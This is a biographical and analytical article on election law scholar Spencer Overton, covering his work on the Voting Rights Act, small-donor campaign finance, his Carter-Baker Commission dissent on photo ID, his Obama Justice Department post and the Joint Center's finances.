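# Spencer Overton: Election Law, the Joint Center, and Artificial Intelligence in Democracy

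## Legal training, early practice and scholarship on voting and political money

Spencer Overton is an American law professor who specializes in election law, which covers voting, districting, campaign money and how elections are run. He teaches at George Washington University Law School, where he directs the Multiracial Democracy Project. He served on the 2005 Carter-Baker Commission on election reform, dissenting from its support for photo identification, and wrote the 2006 book *Stealing Democracy*. He later held a senior post in the Obama Justice Department, and from 2014 to 2023 he ran the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank that works on policy for Black communities. Since then he has written mainly about artificial intelligence, online platforms and elections.

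Overton's work on online platforms grew out of his work on voter suppression, meaning the rules, practices and messages that keep eligible people from voting. By 2020 some of those messages were spreading on social media, and he published an article that year on how states could regulate the platforms to stop them. He testified to Congress in 2020 on online disinformation and in 2023 on deepfakes, which are video, audio or images that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. In this work he asked who takes part in politics and what stops everyone else, as he had for two decades in his work on voting and campaign contributions.

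Overton's CV, GW Law's *Spencer Overton*, gives the dates of his early career. He graduated from Hampton University in Virginia in 1990 with a degree in mass media and journalism, and from Harvard Law School in 1993. He clerked for a year for Damon Keith, a federal appeals judge on the Sixth Circuit, then practised at Dickinson Wright in Detroit from 1994 to 1996. In 1997 he joined Debevoise & Plimpton in Washington, where he worked for the Democratic National Committee. The party was under investigation at the time, as Congress and the Justice Department looked into guests who had stayed overnight in the Lincoln Bedroom of the Clinton White House. Overton drafted memoranda and managed document production, and he learned some of his campaign finance law through this work.

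After a fellowship at Harvard in 1999–2000, Overton taught at the University of California, Davis, until 2002, when he moved to George Washington University. He won tenure there in 2004. From 2003 to 2007 he sat on the boards of Common Cause, a reform group, and the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in federal elections.

### The Voting Rights Act before and after *Shelby County*

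Much of Overton's work concerns the Voting Rights Act, which Congress passed in 1965 after the attack on peaceful marchers in Selma, Alabama. Section 2 of the Act bans racially discriminatory voting rules nationwide, but enforcing it requires a lawsuit. A plaintiff can rely on a rule's discriminatory results. *A Post-Shelby Strategy*, a Yale Law Journal article on voting litigation, notes that proving officials intended to discriminate is harder. Since Overton wrote the articles below, the Supreme Court has narrowed Section 2 by rejecting Louisiana's congressional map in a ruling that limits the use of race in redistricting. He discussed the change on public radio, according to GW Law.

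Under Section 5, nine states and parts of six more needed federal approval, known as preclearance, before they changed any voting rule. A formula in Section 4 determined which places were covered (Yeomans, Stephanopoulos and colleagues, 2014). Most sent their changes to the Justice Department, and a change could go ahead if the Attorney General raised no objection within 60 days (Marcum, 2021). The government making the change had to show that the new rule did not discriminate before anyone voted under it.

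The Voting Rights Act covers both vote denial and vote dilution. Vote denial stops a person from casting a ballot, as a literacy test can. Vote dilution leaves people free to vote but arranges districts or election rules so that their group's votes count for less. Overton collected recent cases of dilution in *Voting Rights Disclosure* (2013). In Nueces County, Texas, Latinos had passed 56% of the population when the county redrew its local districts to weaken their voting power; preclearance blocked the plan in 2012. In Calera, Alabama, officials cut the Black share of the only majority-Black council district from 70% to 30%, and the council lost its sole Black member. Officials in Augusta-Richmond, Georgia, moved local elections from November, when Black voters had made up 52% of the electorate in 2010, to July, when they had made up 43%.

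In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), five Supreme Court justices held that the coverage formula, which determined where preclearance applied, was out of date and therefore unconstitutional. They expressly made no ruling on Section 5, the preclearance requirement itself. Without the formula, however, preclearance has since applied only where a court orders it under Section 3(c), a separate provision known as bail-in.

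Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because one is not getting wet. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Ten Years after Shelby County* (2024) uses that comparison as the test for its review of the decade. The Cato Institute disagrees with Ginsburg. It argues that preclearance was an extraordinary and temporary measure, and that evidence of continuing violations cannot justify restoring it unless the rest of the Act is inadequate to deal with them. The central question is whether the rest of the Act is adequate, and Overton's answer is discussed below.

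### Who pays for campaigns

In his early articles on political money, Overton mostly asked judges to defer to legal limits on it. He also connected money to race, complaining in 2002 that reformers had ignored how past official discrimination shaped the distribution of wealth and thus racial minorities' ability to take part in a system funded by private contributions.

*The Donor Class* (2004) turned this into a general claim. Overton wrote that a small, wealthy and homogeneous group of donors funds most of American politics and so in effect decides which candidates can run a viable campaign. He thought reformers should help more citizens give, through matching funds and tax credits for small contributions, rather than focus on corruption or on evening out candidates' budgets. Critics of reform whom he called "class-blind" saw little to worry about in the effect of wealth on participation.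 Overton replied that disparities in wealth were what kept people from participating, and he claimed support from *McConnell v. FEC*, the 2003 decision that upheld Congress's latest restrictions on campaign money.

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court overruled part of *McConnell*, allowed corporations to spend without limit on elections, and narrowed "corruption" to the exchange of money for official favors. Most reformers looked for new restrictions that might survive. In *The Participation Interest* (2012), Overton urged them to stop, although he had helped lead the Obama administration's work on one such bill, the DISCLOSE Act. Starting from the Court's view that money helps citizens hold officials to account, he argued that the government has an interest in enabling more citizens to use it.

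Overton reports that 64% of eligible Americans voted in November 2008, while about 10% typically give to campaigns and only 0.44% of adults gave $200 or more in 2008. He also reports that families with incomes above $100,000 made up 11% of the population in 2004 and cast 14.9% of the votes, but supplied roughly 80% of the money in contributions over $200.

Overton cites survey research on people who are already politically active to answer the objection that richer people are simply more interested in politics. Income has no relation to the number of hours volunteers put in, but affluent contributors give far more money than other contributors.

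The other half of his explanation is that fundraising takes time. A candidate can raise $25,000 from ten successful calls to people who give $2,500, or from 250 successful calls to people who give $100. People mostly give when asked (one study he cites found that contact from a party made a person 79% more likely to contribute), and candidates ask the rich, so the rich are the ones who give. Any remedy therefore has to make small donors worth a candidate's time.

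Overton offered five ways of doing that:

- a refundable tax credit of up to $100 a year for political contributions
- public matching funds on the first $200 of a contribution
- political action committees (PACs, which pool donations) that accept only small sums but may pass on larger ones to candidates
- freedom for parties to spend small donors' money in unlimited amounts in coordination with candidates
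- possibly, an exemption from public disclosure for people who give $500 or less

He was unsure about the exemption and wanted lawmakers to collect data first, because there was little evidence on how strongly disclosure deters small donors.

His best evidence for refunds came from Minnesota, which gave contributors back up to $50 each. In a survey, 62% of donors with household incomes under $40,000 said the refund had influenced their decision to give, compared with 28% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more, as his theory predicts. But the survey relied on donors' own accounts of their motives, so it does not show how many would have given anyway. Good Authority raised the same doubt about a later bill in Congress, asking whether its combination of a $25 credit and a six-to-one match could turn people who do not normally donate into donors.

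The most serious legal objection to Overton's emphasis on participation came from the reform side. The Supreme Court had refused since 1976 to accept equality as a reason for restricting political money, and the election law scholar Richard Hasen argued that many reforms defended on other grounds were really about political equality and that reformers should say so. If participation is just another name for equality, courts may reject it too. Overton answered that the two are different. Flat public grants to candidates treat everyone equally without involving any citizens, while a system with wide participation can let people who care more give more. He conceded that the ideas overlap and that unequal incomes are the main barrier to giving.

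The distinction seems smaller than he suggests, but his proposals may not depend on it. The Court accepts only a few reasons for laws that restrict contributions and spending, and Overton was mostly proposing subsidies and looser rules.

Another objection is that small donors are ideologues, so having more of them would push candidates to the extremes. Overton replied that extremists already give without encouragement and that incentives would draw in everyone else. He cited no data for this. Election Law Blog, where he became a contributor in 2013, called the article "an important and provocative challenge" to the reform movement.

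*Matching Political Contributions* (2012) develops one of these options. In 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when privately funded opponents outspent them. Without that extra money, flat grants looked too small for serious candidates, who were already refusing them. In 2008 Barack Obama turned down public money for both the primaries and the general election. By Overton's figures, accepting it would have given him $105.8 million and limited his spending to about $126 million, while opting out allowed him to raise $745.7 million. Overton also objected that accepting the general election grant would have barred Obama from taking even a $5 contribution for that contest.

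Overton proposed that the government add six dollars for each of the first $200 that a person gives to a candidate. A $200 contribution would then be worth $1,400 to the candidate, and a $1,000 contribution would be worth $2,200. The larger contribution would be worth about one and a half times as much as the smaller one, instead of five times as much. Overton hoped the Supreme Court would uphold the plan because people could still give $1,000.

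New York City already matched the first $175 of a contribution at six to one. Overton reports that candidates there collected over half their money from people who gave $250 or less, compared with 5% in California, which had no such match. This comparison overstates the gap in private giving, because the New York figure counts the public match as small donors' money. A footnote in *The Participation Interest* puts their share of private money alone at 32%. That is still well above 5%, though differences other than the matching program could explain part of the gap.

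His two 2012 articles also give different figures for how much the match raised participation. One says that seven times as many New Yorkers gave to city races as to state races, and the other says four times as many. *The Participation Interest* reports that 1.39% of the voting-age population gave to city races and 0.34% to state races, which supports the lower figure. Overton acknowledged that 1.39% is far below voter turnout. The match appears to change whose money candidates depend on much more than how many people give.

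Bradley Smith, a leading skeptic of campaign finance regulation, objected that an incumbent government should not shape the debate voters use to judge it. Overton answered that the state already registers voters, prints ballots and opens polling places, and that public matching funds are another platform of this kind. Matching funds have an advantage over flat grants in this respect because citizens decide where the money goes. He estimated the cost at less than 0.07% of government spending. He also defended "bundlers", the volunteers who gather other people's contributions for a candidate, and disclosed in a footnote that he had served on Obama's national finance committee for the 2008 and 2012 elections.

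### What could replace preclearance

*Voting Rights Disclosure* came out a few months after *Shelby County* as a reply to Samuel Issacharoff, a law professor at New York University. Overton and Issacharoff had both advised Obama's campaign, and both wanted Congress to make officials publish changes to voting rules.

Issacharoff thought the civil rights model had reached the end of its usefulness. He wrote in *Voting Rights at 50* (2015) that most of the work of enfranchisement had been done by the time he entered the field in the 1980s. He saw the modern threats as partisan, such as strict identification rules and cuts to early voting, often in battleground states such as Ohio. He wanted Congress to rely on the Elections Clause, which gives it power over federal elections, and to protect all voters without making that protection depend on race. Election Academy's *Could Disclosure Be the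 Way Forward for Voting Rights?* (2013) quotes his argument that disclosure would spare challengers the expense of uncovering a state's reasons for a rule and would make false reasons easier to attack.

Overton thought Issacharoff's plan would miss most of the problem. The Elections Clause covers only federal elections, but the changes that go unnoticed are local ones, to county commissions, school boards and city boundaries. A new district map in a Texas county doesn't get the national coverage that a strict identification law does. Overton calculated from Justice Department records that at least 86.4% of the changes that had drawn Section 5 objections since 2000 would have gone undisclosed under the plan.

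The number supports his argument well, but it measures Issacharoff's plan against a list of racially discriminatory changes in the places that Section 5 covered, which did not include Ohio. It shows what a federal-only rule would lose from the old system, but not how much partisan manipulation the rule might catch elsewhere.

Overton's version would use the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans racial discrimination in voting, to extend disclosure to state and local elections. Where minority populations were significant and voting split along racial lines, officials would have to report the expected effect of every change on racial and language minorities. For a new district map or an annexation, they would also have to provide population figures from before and after, along with maps. He credited the idea to earlier proposals by Heather Gerken and by Bruce Cain and Daniel Tokaji.

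The deeper disagreement was over whether race still deserved separate treatment if politicians were really after partisan advantage. Overton said the motive makes no difference. In the late 1800s, politicians shut out Black voters because many Black voters supported Republicans, and few people would now call that ordinary party competition. Where race predicts how people vote, a party can gain by weakening a racial group's voting power, and it then has less reason to seek that group's support. Overton thought Congress could adopt protections for minorities as well as protections for everyone. But he admitted in a footnote that election reforms that look partisan might drive away the Republican votes the Voting Rights Act needed.

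Overton also doubted that disclosure would be enough, because a clever official can write a statement that is technically true but gives a challenger nothing useful. He therefore wanted to restore preclearance for places with recent violations, under a court's supervision and for a limited time. Herman, writing in the Yale Law Journal, interprets the bail-in provision as already allowing courts to act after any constitutional violation, whether or not it involves intentional racial discrimination. Overton asked Congress to let courts use the provision after any voting rights violation, including one based only on discriminatory effect.

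Overton disagrees with the view that ordinary lawsuits under the rest of the Act are adequate. He wrote that such suits often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and almost always need expert witnesses. In 2009, Runnels County, Texas, which has about 11,500 people, defied a court order to put a bilingual worker in every polling place, and none of its polling places complied. Overton would have made governments prove in court that a change was fair and that no less harmful alternative existed, much as employers must justify their practices in some discrimination cases. A 2014 bill to update the Act included a section on notice and transparency, which Yeomans and colleagues discuss, but Congress never passed the bill.

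## The 2005 election commissions: photo identification and voting after a felony

Overton was already arguing in 2005 that officials should have to justify rules that make voting harder. That year he served on a Democratic Party commission on the presidential primary calendar and on the Commission on Federal Election Reform. The second is commonly called the Carter-Baker Commission after its chairmen, former President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, and former Secretary of State James Baker, a Republican.

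The Carter-Baker Commission had 21 members from both parties. It was organized by a center at American University, without a request from Congress or the White House, and had no official standing. Courts and legislatures have still treated its conclusions with the respect they give official commissions, according to Bunk, a site that collects writing on American history.

### The Real ID proposal

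In September 2005 the commission published 87 recommendations, and the one on photo identification was very controversial. Two-thirds of Americans then lived in places that did not ask most voters for any document. Poll workers there found the voter's name on a list and took a signature, an oath or a date of birth. Federal law required a document from first-time voters who had registered by mail, but a utility bill or bank statement was enough. Only Georgia and Indiana, which both passed new laws that year, required photo identification at the polls.

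The commission wanted every state to go further. It proposed that from 2010 voters show a driver's license or state identity card that met the federal standards Congress had just set in the Real ID Act. Until then, voters without one could have their signatures checked instead. After that, a voter who came without the card would have 48 hours to show it to an election office. States would give non-drivers a free card and send out mobile offices to reach them. Absentee voters would need only a matching signature.

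The commission conceded that it had no evidence of extensive fraud, but argued that some fraud occurs and that a small amount could decide a close election. It also worried about public confidence. Polls just before the 2004 election had found that only a third of Americans were confident their ballot would be counted. Carter and Baker thought a single national rule would be fairer than differing state rules that might discriminate. They also said that 100 democracies use identity cards without any fear of infringing voters' rights, according to VOA's *Commission Recommends Reforms for US Electoral System*.

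At least one member had a more practical reason. Shirley Malcom told Murphy-Sweeney, for *Access denied* (2007), that she had supported the recommendation only because she expected everyone to have a Real ID soon. But Arkansas, Maine and Idaho had passed resolutions rejecting the Real ID Act by 2007, and the federal government did not begin enforcing it at airports until May 2025.

### A dissent of 250 words

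Overton dissented, as did Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, and Raul Yzaguirre, a former president of the National Council of La Raza, a Latino civil rights group. In a statement that appears in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Critiques of Today's Carter-Baker Election Commission Report*, Overton complained that the commission had rejected his 597-word dissent and allowed him only 250 words. He said he first heard of the limit at the final meeting. He put the full version on his own website.

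According to the published report, the commission "asked" some members to keep to 250 words. Daniel Tokaji, an election law scholar who had advised the commission but had no part in its deliberations, writes in *The Carter-Baker Report* that it required them to. He thought the commission's leaders were trying to create an appearance of consensus. Years later, a former member defended the commission in the Heritage Foundation's *The Federal Election Reform Commission Must No Longer Be Ignored* and listed Daschle among those who had agreed on its recommendations, without mentioning his dissent on this one.

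Overton also objected to how the commission worked. It held two hearings, spent less than three hours on identification and related matters, and took no public comment. One of its experts was John Fund, a *Wall Street Journal* commentator who had written a book on voter fraud, and Overton complained that it had not brought in academics.

He made the longer case with three lawyers from the Brennan Center for Justice, a voting rights group at New York University. Weiser, Levitt and colleagues (2005), in *Response to the Report of the 2005 Commission on Federal Election Reform*, pointed out that under the commission's plan a voter could not use a valid US passport or a military identity card. They also thought the free card would not be free in practice, because a person would have to prove their name, date of birth, Social Security number, address and citizenship to get one. A certified birth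 certificate cost $10 to $45, and a passport cost $85. People would also have to travel to get the card, and Georgia had only 56 offices issuing identity cards for its 159 counties, with none in Atlanta.

Carter had called Georgia's law a discriminatory poll tax. Overton replied in a Roll Call op-ed, *The Carter-Baker ID Card Proposal*, that Carter's own plan was stricter than Georgia's law and would rely on the same offices. Georgia's mobile program had one bus, which ran from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. Overton granted that most Americans would bring the card if they had to, and that some who forgot it would come back within 48 hours. Senior Democrats, including the party chairman Howard Dean, also opposed the plan, according to *For the Record* (2005), from Steny Hoyer's office.

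### Weighing fraud against exclusion

Overton's main contribution was a test for photo identification requirements. He thought lawmakers should count the fraudulent and legitimate votes a requirement would stop, and reject it if it would stop more legitimate ones. He gave an early example in Roll Call's *The Problems With Requiring ID at the Polls*, arguing that a requirement hurts democracy if 0.01% of votes are fraudulent and it cuts legitimate turnout by 5%.

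Overton's dissent cited an estimate that 6% to 10% of voting-age Americans, or about 11 to 19 million people, had neither a driver's license nor a state photo card. The estimate came from a commission that Carter had chaired in 2001 with former President Gerald Ford. According to Election Updates, a blog by election researchers, Overton wrote that the 2005 commission "does not and cannot establish" that its plan would stop even one fraudulent vote for every 1,000 eligible voters it excluded. Nobody had measured that ratio, and his claim was about the commission's lack of evidence.

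By these figures, 60,000 to 100,000 people in a state with one million adults would lack a card. If the rule kept all of them from voting, it would have to stop 60 to 100 fraudulent votes to reach Overton's ratio of one per 1,000.

But many people without a card don't vote anyway, and others would get one if they needed it. Suppose that 600,000 people in this state vote and 30,000 of them have no card. If nine in ten of those 30,000 get one, the rule keeps out 3,000 voters, or 5 percent of the original 60,000.

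The rate of fraud matters just as much. In Washington State's 2004 election for governor, a court found 25 illegal votes of the relevant kinds among 2.8 million ballots. Six were cast by people who had voted twice and 19 in the names of the dead. At that rate, the imaginary state would have about five illegal votes, compared with 3,000 lost ones. Investigators in Milwaukee found about 100 questionable cases among 70,000 people who had registered on election day in 2004, or one in 700. If all those cases were fraud and the rate was the same among all voters, the state would have about 860 fraudulent votes. At that rate, if 99 in 100 of the voters without a card managed to get one, the rule would keep only 300 people from voting and would pass Overton's test.

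That combination is unlikely. Prosecutors had charged only four people from the Milwaukee group by December 2005. One of those cases was dismissed, one ended in an acquittal and one in a hung jury. Still, the result depends heavily on how many people get a card, and in 2005 Overton could not say how many would.

He developed the test in *Voter Identification* (Overton, 2006), a draft of an article that the *Michigan Law Review* published in 2007. In it he raised the possibility that a photo requirement would deter "over 6,700" legitimate votes for every fraudulent one. The number seems to come from dividing the 6% of adults without a card by Washington's rate of illegal votes. If so, he counted every adult without a card as a lost voter and assumed that a check at the polls would have stopped all 25 illegal votes, although he noted that most or all of the votes in dead people's names were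 absentee ballots. The draft also misprints two fraud rates. Four cases in Ohio among nine million votes come to about 0.00004%, roughly 100 times the percentage he gives, and his figure for federal prosecutions has the same error.

Elsewhere in the article, Overton is more careful. He says fewer people might lose their vote because those without cards may be poorer and vote less, some have passports, and some will get a card. He adds that the number could also be higher because people lose cards, leave them at home, or move and don't update the address.

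Supporters of the rule reasonably replied to the low fraud figures that impersonation is hard to detect, since a poll worker who never asks for identification will rarely catch anyone. Overton agreed that prosecutions probably miss some fraud, and he proposed other ways to measure it. Researchers could ask a random sample of recorded voters whether they had voted, or check how many dead people still on the rolls were recorded as voting.

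Overton proposed studying the affidavits that some states let voters sign when they had no photo identification. In South Dakota's 2004 primary, 2% of voters signed one, but in five mainly Native American counties the share was between 4% and 16%. These figures gave some idea of who would have trouble under a stricter rule. Researchers could also use the affidavits to estimate the maximum rate of fraud. If they could confirm that 95% of the signers were genuine, then at most 0.1% of all ballots in the state were fraudulent. Overton admitted that this would miss impostors who left when a poll worker offered them the form.

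He and four other law professors asked the Justice Department to look at affidavits of this kind before it approved Georgia's law under the Voting Rights Act. The department approved the law without the affidavits. An assistant attorney general wrote that the request implied minorities were more likely to forget or lose their identification, an implication he called "incredibly demeaning".

Overton's test leaves out public confidence, which was half of the commission's case. He cites an April 2006 poll in which 81% of Americans favored a photo ID requirement. His answer to such appeals to common sense was mostly to attack the comparison between voting and boarding a plane or buying alcohol. He argued that an airline has no reason to turn away honest passengers, while a politician may gain when certain groups don't vote.

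The title of Overton's book *Stealing Democracy: The New Politics of Voter Suppression*, published by Norton in June 2006, reflects the same concern with politicians' motives. According to his CV, the book also covers gerrymandering, the Voting Rights Act, polarization and voting machines. Also in June 2006, he testified at a House hearing on noncitizen voting and identification rules.

### *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board*

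In 2008, the Supreme Court upheld Indiana's law by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens, usually one of the Court's liberals, wrote the main opinion for himself and two others. He cited the Carter-Baker report on both the risk of fraud and the need to protect public confidence, which he treated as a separate interest. *The Future of Supreme Court Jurisprudence Concerning the Regulation of Elections* (Bell and Johnson, 2008) gives a sympathetic account of the decision. Charles Bell's law partner, Colleen McAndrews, had been one of the commission's expert panelists.

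Neither side had much evidence. Indiana admitted that it knew of nobody who had tried to vote at a polling place under a false identity. The challengers could not identify any resident whom the law would stop from voting. The trial judge had rejected their expert's report and relied on an estimate that 99% of Indiana's voting-age population already had suitable identification, much higher than Overton's national figures would suggest. The challengers lost *Crawford* for lack of evidence, whereas under Overton's approach the state would have lost for that reason.

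Stevens wrote that Indiana's law would have been unconstitutional if voters had to pay for an identification card, but that for most people a trip to the motor vehicle office was not a substantial burden. Indiana also let people cast a provisional ballot and sign an affidavit within ten days if they were too poor to get identification or had religious objections to photographs. The commission's plan had no such exception. Stevens left room for a later challenge if someone could prove that the law severely burdened a particular group.

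Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the appeals court's opinion upholding Indiana's law in *Crawford*, later changed his mind. In *Crawford*, he reasoned that the absence of prosecutions might only mean that the old rules made impersonation hard to catch. When the 7th Circuit declined to rehear *Ruthelle Frank v. Scott Walker* (2014), a case about Wisconsin's law, he dissented and wrote that the movement for photo identification had placed an undue burden on the right to vote.

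Advocates of stricter rules still cite the commission. In its 2026 proposals, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quotes the commission on public confidence and reports almost 1,500 instances of voter fraud in its own database. Overton's earlier objection applies here. Americans cast about 196 million ballots between October 2002 and August 2005 alone, so 1,500 cases over a longer period would be a tiny share of the total.

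### Turnout under strict identification laws

Overton asked lawmakers to wait for better studies. Researchers at Rutgers and Ohio State completed an early one for a federal agency in June 2006. It found that states with strict identification rules had lower turnout, but this was only a correlation, and such states may differ in many other ways.

Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons addressed that problem in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (2021). They used a national voter database with about 1.6 billion observations from 2008 to 2018 to compare changes in turnout over the same years in states that adopted strict laws and states that did not. Their most demanding estimate was a fall of 0.1 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no significant negative effect on any racial group. Nonwhite turnout rose by 1.4 points relative to white turnout, which was also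 within the margin of error.

This is strong evidence against the prediction that millions of people would lose their vote, at least under the laws that states passed. Those laws generally accept more documents than the commission's plan would have. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 2.8. In a state with one million adults, a fall of 3 points would mean 30,000 fewer voters. Cantoni and Pons also found that campaigns contacted more nonwhite voters after the laws passed, which may have hidden a modest effect.

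A study of total turnout can miss harm to a small group. In *The Durable Differential Deterrent Effects of Strict Photo Identification Laws* (2022), Justin Grimmer and Jesse Yoder studied North Carolina's registered voters without identification, about 3% of the total. The state enforced its photo identification law in the 2016 primary, and a court then suspended it. Compared with similar voters who had identification, those without it were 0.7 percentage points less likely to vote in the primary and 2.6 points less likely to vote that November, when identification was no longer required. Perhaps they had not heard that the law had been suspended. A 2.6-point drop among 3% of voters lowers overall turnout by less than 0.1 points, far too little for a national comparison to detect.

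The two studies are therefore compatible, and strict laws may still fail Overton's test even though his large numbers were wrong. A law that keeps a few hundred people per million from voting does more harm than good if it stops only five fraudulent votes. Cantoni and Pons found no effect on fraud. They also found no effect on people's perception of fraud, which weakens the argument that strict laws increase public confidence in elections.

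States have nevertheless continued to adopt identification rules. By 2025, 36 states asked for or required identification at the polls, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, though many accept documents without a photo or let voters sign an affidavit. Wisconsin voters added the state's photo ID requirement to its constitution in April 2025.

Overton's CV credits his dissent with laying "the groundwork for modern arguments" against unnecessary voting restrictions. Some independent evidence suggests that he influenced litigation. Gordon (2022) attached the response Overton wrote with the Brennan Center as an exhibit to *Declarations of Matthew Gordon*, 17 years after its release, along with pages from Cantoni and Pons.

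### The primary calendar and Iowa

The Democratic Party set up its 40-member commission to reconsider the order in which states vote for a presidential nominee. Overton writes in his CV that he worked with its chairs, Alexis Herman and David Price, to move more diverse states such as South Carolina toward the front, and that the change mattered for the nominations of Barack Obama in 2008 and Joe Biden in 2020. Both men won important victories in South Carolina, but Overton's share of the credit is harder to establish because the party made the final choice of early states in 2006, after the commission had finished.

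While on this commission, Overton also pressed Iowa to restore the vote to people who had completed felony sentences. By his account, Iowa was then one of four states that barred all such people from voting, and a quarter of its Black adults could not vote because of a conviction. Iowa's leaders probably had some reason to listen to him, because the commission was reviewing the order of the Democratic contests and Iowa's came first.

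Governor Tom Vilsack, a Democrat, restored their rights by executive order in July 2005. Overton's CV says that the order covered over 80,000 people and that he "conceived of and drove" the effort to encourage the change. A National Urban League biography gives the number as 98,000 and credits his work with bringing the change about. Neither gives a source for its number, and the difference might come from counting people at different dates.

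The Carter-Baker Commission also recommended restoring the vote to most people with felony convictions after they had served their sentences. Weiser and colleagues, Overton among them, called this too restrictive because it excluded people convicted of some offenses and made everyone else wait until they had completed every term of the sentence. Vilsack's order also made people wait, but it did not exclude anyone because of the type of crime.

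Vilsack's order lasted less than six years. Terry Branstad, a Republican, ended the automatic restoration of voting rights when he took office in January 2011, and people who finished their sentences after that had to apply to the governor individually. In August 2020 Kim Reynolds, also a Republican, brought automatic restoration back for most people who had completed their sentences, but not for those convicted of homicide. A later governor can revoke her order, as Branstad did Vilsack's.

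## The Obama Justice Department and the Joint Center, 2007 to 2023

Overton joined Barack Obama's presidential campaign in April 2007 and chaired its committee on government reform until the election. The committee's experts, who numbered over 150 according to Overton and over 140 according to GW Law, wrote briefing papers on lobbying, ethics, campaign finance and voting rights.

During the transition he led the review of the Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency that issues guidelines for running elections, and GW Law says he also helped write the new administration's ethics guidelines. The Obama-Biden Transition's *Agency Review Teams* lists him among 16 team leaders for justice and civil rights but does not name his agency. The commission had no commissioners left by July 2026, after the White House fired its two Democrats and the last Republican resigned, according to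 NOTUS's *Trump Purges Election Assistance Commission*.

In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported that Overton had raised at least $500,000 for Obama. It cited his Justice Department job as an example of how the administration rewarded its fundraisers. It also juxtaposed his fundraising with a line he wrote in 2003, that the influence of big donors leaves most citizens "effectively excluded from an important stage of the political process." Overton declined to comment. The White House said that raising money did not get people jobs or disqualify them.

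Nearly 80% of the people who raised more than $500,000 took important posts, compared with fewer than one in five of those who raised around $50,000. Fundraising probably helped people get considered, but it is harder to say that it decided Overton's appointment, since he had been publishing on election law for nine years and had just run the campaign's policy committee on the subject.

### The Office of Legal Policy

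In February 2009 Overton became Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General in the Office of Legal Policy. The office coordinates policy within the Justice Department and with other agencies, including new regulations and testimony to Congress. It also works with the White House Counsel to vet and interview candidates for federal judgeships.

The office had no confirmed head for most of his time there. The Senate Judiciary Committee says it approved Christopher Schroeder for the job in July 2009, but the full Senate did not confirm him until April 2010, three months before Overton left. Overton says he was the senior political appointee in charge of the handover from the Bush administration and managed three deputies, a chief of staff and more than 25 lawyers and other staff. He also helped Sonia Sotomayor rehearse for her Supreme Court hearings.

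Overton co-chaired a group on how to keep people who leave prison from returning. Its 90-page report made 29 proposals, including more job training for prisoners and a council of federal departments to coordinate the work. Attorney General Eric Holder convened such a council in January 2011. In a biography he gave Congress in 2020, Overton wrote that many of the proposals had been carried out, but he did not specify which.

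His account of his election work is harder to check because he describes leading policy efforts together with other officials. On *Citizens United*, he helped Solicitor General Elena Kagan prepare to defend the limits on corporate spending, and the government lost 5–4. He then worked on the administration's response. The DISCLOSE Act would have required more disclosure of the donors behind campaign advertising and made the sponsors of television ads approve them personally. The House passed a version in June 2010. The bill failed to advance in the Senate that September, when 59 senators voted to proceed, one fewer than needed, as Memoli reported in *Disclose Act fails to advance in Senate*. All the Democrats and none of the Republicans voted to proceed.

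Democrats reintroduced the DISCLOSE Act in March 2026. Senator Whitehouse's office (2026) reports that undisclosed election spending rose from less than $5 million in 2006 to more than $1.9 billion in 2024. The office is promoting the bill, but its 2024 figure comes from the Brennan Center. The new version would also apply the rules on approving ads to online ads, according to the office's summary, *DISCLOSE Act of 2026*.

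The Military and Overseas Voter Empowerment Act became law in October 2009. It required states to send absentee ballots to soldiers and other Americans abroad at least 45 days before a federal election, unless the Defense Department granted a waiver. Overton says he worked on "conceptualizing and implementing" policies related to the Act, but other people did much of the visible work. Senator Charles Schumer's Rules Committee held a hearing on these voters' problems in May 2009, according to the Congressional Record's *Military and Overseas Voter Empowerment (MOVE) Act of 2009* (2010). The Civil Rights Division, a different part of the Justice Department, was responsible for suing states.

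The best-documented results also came after Overton resigned in July 2010. The Defense Department refused waivers to six jurisdictions that August, according to the Justice Department's *Uniformed and Overseas Citizens Absentee Voting Act Annual Report to Congress* (2010). For the November election, the Justice Department got court orders or agreements in 14 jurisdictions. Thomas E. Perez, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, said this directly helped about 65,000 voters.

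Eversole (2010), a former lawyer in the department's Voting Section, had complained in July that his old office was arguing for less than 45 days. The later settlements partly support his complaint. Wisconsin agreed to send its ballots by October 1, 32 days before the election, and to accept them until November 19. That gave voters 49 days, but 17 of them came after the election. The Heritage Foundation's *A President's Opportunity* also criticized the administration's record in 2010 and urged Obama to make military voters a priority.

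### The Joint Center's collapse and recovery

The Joint Center opened in 1970 to support newly elected Black officials, many of whom had come from civil rights activism and were new to governing, according to its *About* page. Its researchers counted Black elected officials and studied how Black Americans voted. David Bositis, who did this work there for 23 years, told Our Weekly (2014) that lawyers needed such research for voting rights and redistricting cases.

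Overton, already a board member, became interim president in February 2014, when the Center was running out of money. The previous president had left at the end of 2013, and by late June 2014 Bositis and at least seven other employees had also left. Our Weekly described the Center's political arm as "gutted". Bositis said the Center no longer emphasized politics and that "right now, they're a health group". Overton was working without a salary. At the annual dinner that June, he appealed for support, and a coalition of Black officials' organizations promised to help revive the political research, according to The Seattle Medium's *Black Policy Group Vows To Rescue Joint Center*. The people organizing the effort admitted the dinner would not raise enough.

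Overton writes in his CV that he suspended the Joint Center's operations in 2014, eliminated a "multimillion-dollar debt" within 18 months, and eventually brought net assets to over $11 million. The Center's tax filings, which appear in ProPublica's *Joint Center For Political And Economic Studies Inc*, support the main figures.

| Year | Revenue | Liabilities at year-end | Net assets at year-end |
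|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 | $7.14 million | $2.36 million | $5.99 million |
| 2013 | $4.62 million | $2.18 million | $2.89 million |
| 2014 | $0.79 million | $0.22 million | $0.14 million |
| 2015 | $0.58 million | $0.03 million | $0.31 million |
| 2019 | $1.23 million | $0.12 million | $1.59 million |
| 2020 | $5.99 million | $0.48 million | $6.28 million |
| 2021 | $7.29 million | $0.21 million | $11.15 million |
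| 2024 | $3.45 million | $0.97 million | $10.57 million |

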